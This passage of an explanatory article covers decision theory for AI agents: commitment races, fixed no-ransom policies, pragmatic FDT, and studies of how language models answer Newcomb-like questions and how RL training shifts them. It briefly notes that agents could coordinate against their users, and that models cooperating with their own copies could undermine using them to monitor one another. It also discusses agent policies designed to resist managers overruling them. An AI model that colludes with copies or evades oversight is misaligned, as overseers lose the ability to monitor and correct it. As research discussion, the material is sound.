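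Committing has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other agent has committed is below 12%. If both agents put that chance at 10%, both commit. When they discover this, each can see that it would be $22 million better off giving way, but if both keep to their policies, they will fight.

FDT might prevent this if the agents are copies. Each would realise that if it commits, the other almost certainly will too, and so neither would commit. Agents from rival companies may not be similar enough for this reasoning to work. Each agent also has to decide how long to think. If it commits early, it knows little about the other agent, but if it waits, the other may commit first.

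*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, explores a way to make such conflicts less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that none of them is worse off than it would otherwise be. For example, they might agree to replace a destructive fight with a less destructive one. The agenda describes a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues in which no agent does worse than if it had given in completely, which here would guarantee each side at least $2 million. But the result relies on assumptions that CLR wants to relax, and agents that adopt such an arrangement too late may lose the chance to use it.

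Another possibility is a compulsory delay before commitments become binding, so that each agent can withdraw after learning what the others have done. But the agents might then race to exploit the delay.

### When other people bear the loss

The agent in MacAskill's case is alone in the universe, so nobody else suffers if she takes Left. But AI agents usually act on behalf of people. Suppose a hospital uses an agent that never pays ransoms, and a criminal encrypts the hospital's records anyway. The agent keeps to its policy, and patients go without treatment.

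The patients might have accepted this policy in advance if it made an attack on their own hospital much less likely. That justification fails if the benefits go mainly to the agent's other customers. Many copies of a model may also follow the same policy, so if it leads to disaster in one decision out of a million, a widely used model will cause disasters regularly.

A designer could let the hospital's managers overrule the agent, but if they would use that power to pay a ransom and save their patients, the hospital would lose the full protection of a fixed policy. A well-informed criminal would predict that the managers would pay, so the agent's refusal would no longer deter the criminal.

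### What an agent gains by keeping to a policy

An agent that reconsiders after every threat is an attractive target for anyone who can predict it, so an agent that is certain to refuse may receive fewer threats, as in the ransomware version of the bomb case. A software agent could also show others that it will refuse by letting them inspect or test its code. Game theorists have studied programs that read each other's code before they play, and found that they can cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

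The ability to keep agreements without a court would help AI agents trade with one another, but it could also help them work together against their users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 notes that models inclined towards EDT might be better at cooperating with their own copies, even without communicating. This could make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them, but harder for developers to use such models to monitor one another.

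Designers can get some of these benefits without making an agent fully updateless. They could have it refuse ransoms and keep signed contracts, but allow it to reconsider when the loss would exceed some limit. However, an extortionist who knew the limit could threaten a loss just above it. A general rule is also attractive, mainly because designers cannot list every useful commitment in advance.

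### Falling back on CDT

Pragmatic FDT, which the decision theorist behind the ransomware version proposed in July 2026, limits when an agent responds to predictions. The agent decides in four steps:

1. It works out what CDT recommends and the expected utility of doing it.
2. It looks for processes elsewhere in the world that seem to match its own decision process, such as a copy or a simulation.
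3. For each match, it finds the policy that would do best if the match were real. It weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world ignores its policy.
4. It adopts the best of these policies if that has a higher expected utility than following CDT. If not, it follows CDT.

The agent has to find evidence for a match in ordinary ways. It can run two programs on many inputs and compare their outputs, or test a self-proclaimed predictor in randomised trials. A note from a stranger is much weaker evidence, so in any realistic version of the bomb case the agent would doubt the story too much to take Left.

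This rule helps against false claims about predictions. If someone tries to extort money with a supposed prediction, the agent is meant to ignore it and follow CDT. But following CDT also leaves the agent vulnerable to ordinary blackmail. If the agent can't confirm that a blackmailer predicted its response, it will pay, which gives blackmailers a reason to hide their methods.

The rule also puts no limit on how much the agent will sacrifice once it accepts that a match is real. If the agent is sure that MacAskill's predictor simulated it facing the same bomb and note, pragmatic FDT recommends taking Left. The default protects the agent only when it has good reason to doubt the story.

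### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published DTBench, as it is now known, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 537 questions. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, such as those about what CDT recommends in a given case, and random guessing would score 40% on them. The other 130 ask about the attitudes of the model being tested, such as whether it would take one box.

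*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, a forum post, summarises the 2024 finding that models that scored better on the factual questions and on general tests of ability were more likely to one-box. It also describes a June 2025 test in which every model one-boxed. The post's author then questioned models available in early 2026 and found that they one-box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. FDT recommends both choices, but EDT does too if the tickle defence works, so the answers don't show which theory the models prefer.

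Anthropic gave the 2024 questions to its recent models and again found that those with a better understanding of decision theory agreed more with EDT. Agreement also rose when a model spent more computation on its answer. The test scores agreement only with CDT and EDT, so Anthropic also looked for mentions of FDT in Claude Mythos 5's reasoning. It found 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

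| Mythos 5's conclusion | Transcripts | Times it chose FDT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT against CDT | 90 | 90 |
| FDT agrees with CDT against EDT | 12 | 10 |

The second row suggests that the model leans towards FDT rather than EDT, but there are only twelve cases, and no human expert checked what FDT recommends in them. In one case, a version of XOR blackmail, Mythos 5 recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and discussed which answer was expected, so it may have been repeating the paper's conclusion.

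Some of the attitude questions are also ambiguous. In one example, from a comment under *Opus 4.7 part 1 the model card*, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more like a CDT agent, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also think no warning is necessary.

Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) reports an experiment in which the language model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The researchers scored each attempt against other attempts by the same model and reinforced those that beat the average. If a share c of the other attempts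 cooperate, the average scores are:

- Cooperating: c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1
- Defecting: c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating in every case, so the training favours it, even though a model that always cooperates with its copies earns more than one that always defects. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. The researchers made the effect as easy as possible to observe and don't know how large it would be in ordinary training.

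The same kind of training would probably teach a model to take Right in the bomb case. If the forecast came from the model's other attempts, its choice in one attempt could not affect the forecast for that attempt, and it would score higher by taking Right whenever it saw a bomb.

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models play a prisoner's dilemma when told how similar the other player is to them. The similarity score ranged from 0% to 100%, with ten trials at each score. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, and tended to reason as if the other player were independent even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o's choices were fairly random at every score.

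None of these studies reports how a model answers the bomb case, and the answer can't be confidently guessed from their results. CDT and EDT both recommend Right in that case, so a test that compares only those two theories can't detect a preference for Left. A model may also endorse FDT in general without accepting everything it recommends. In the Kimi study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 of 100 trials, but the question didn't mention a bomb.

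Since Mythos 5 recognised XOR blackmail, a test of the bomb case would need to disguise the story. It should also vary the predictor's error rate. A model that follows FDT should switch from Left to Right when the predictor becomes too unreliable, whereas a model that has only memorised FDT's published answer might keep taking Left.
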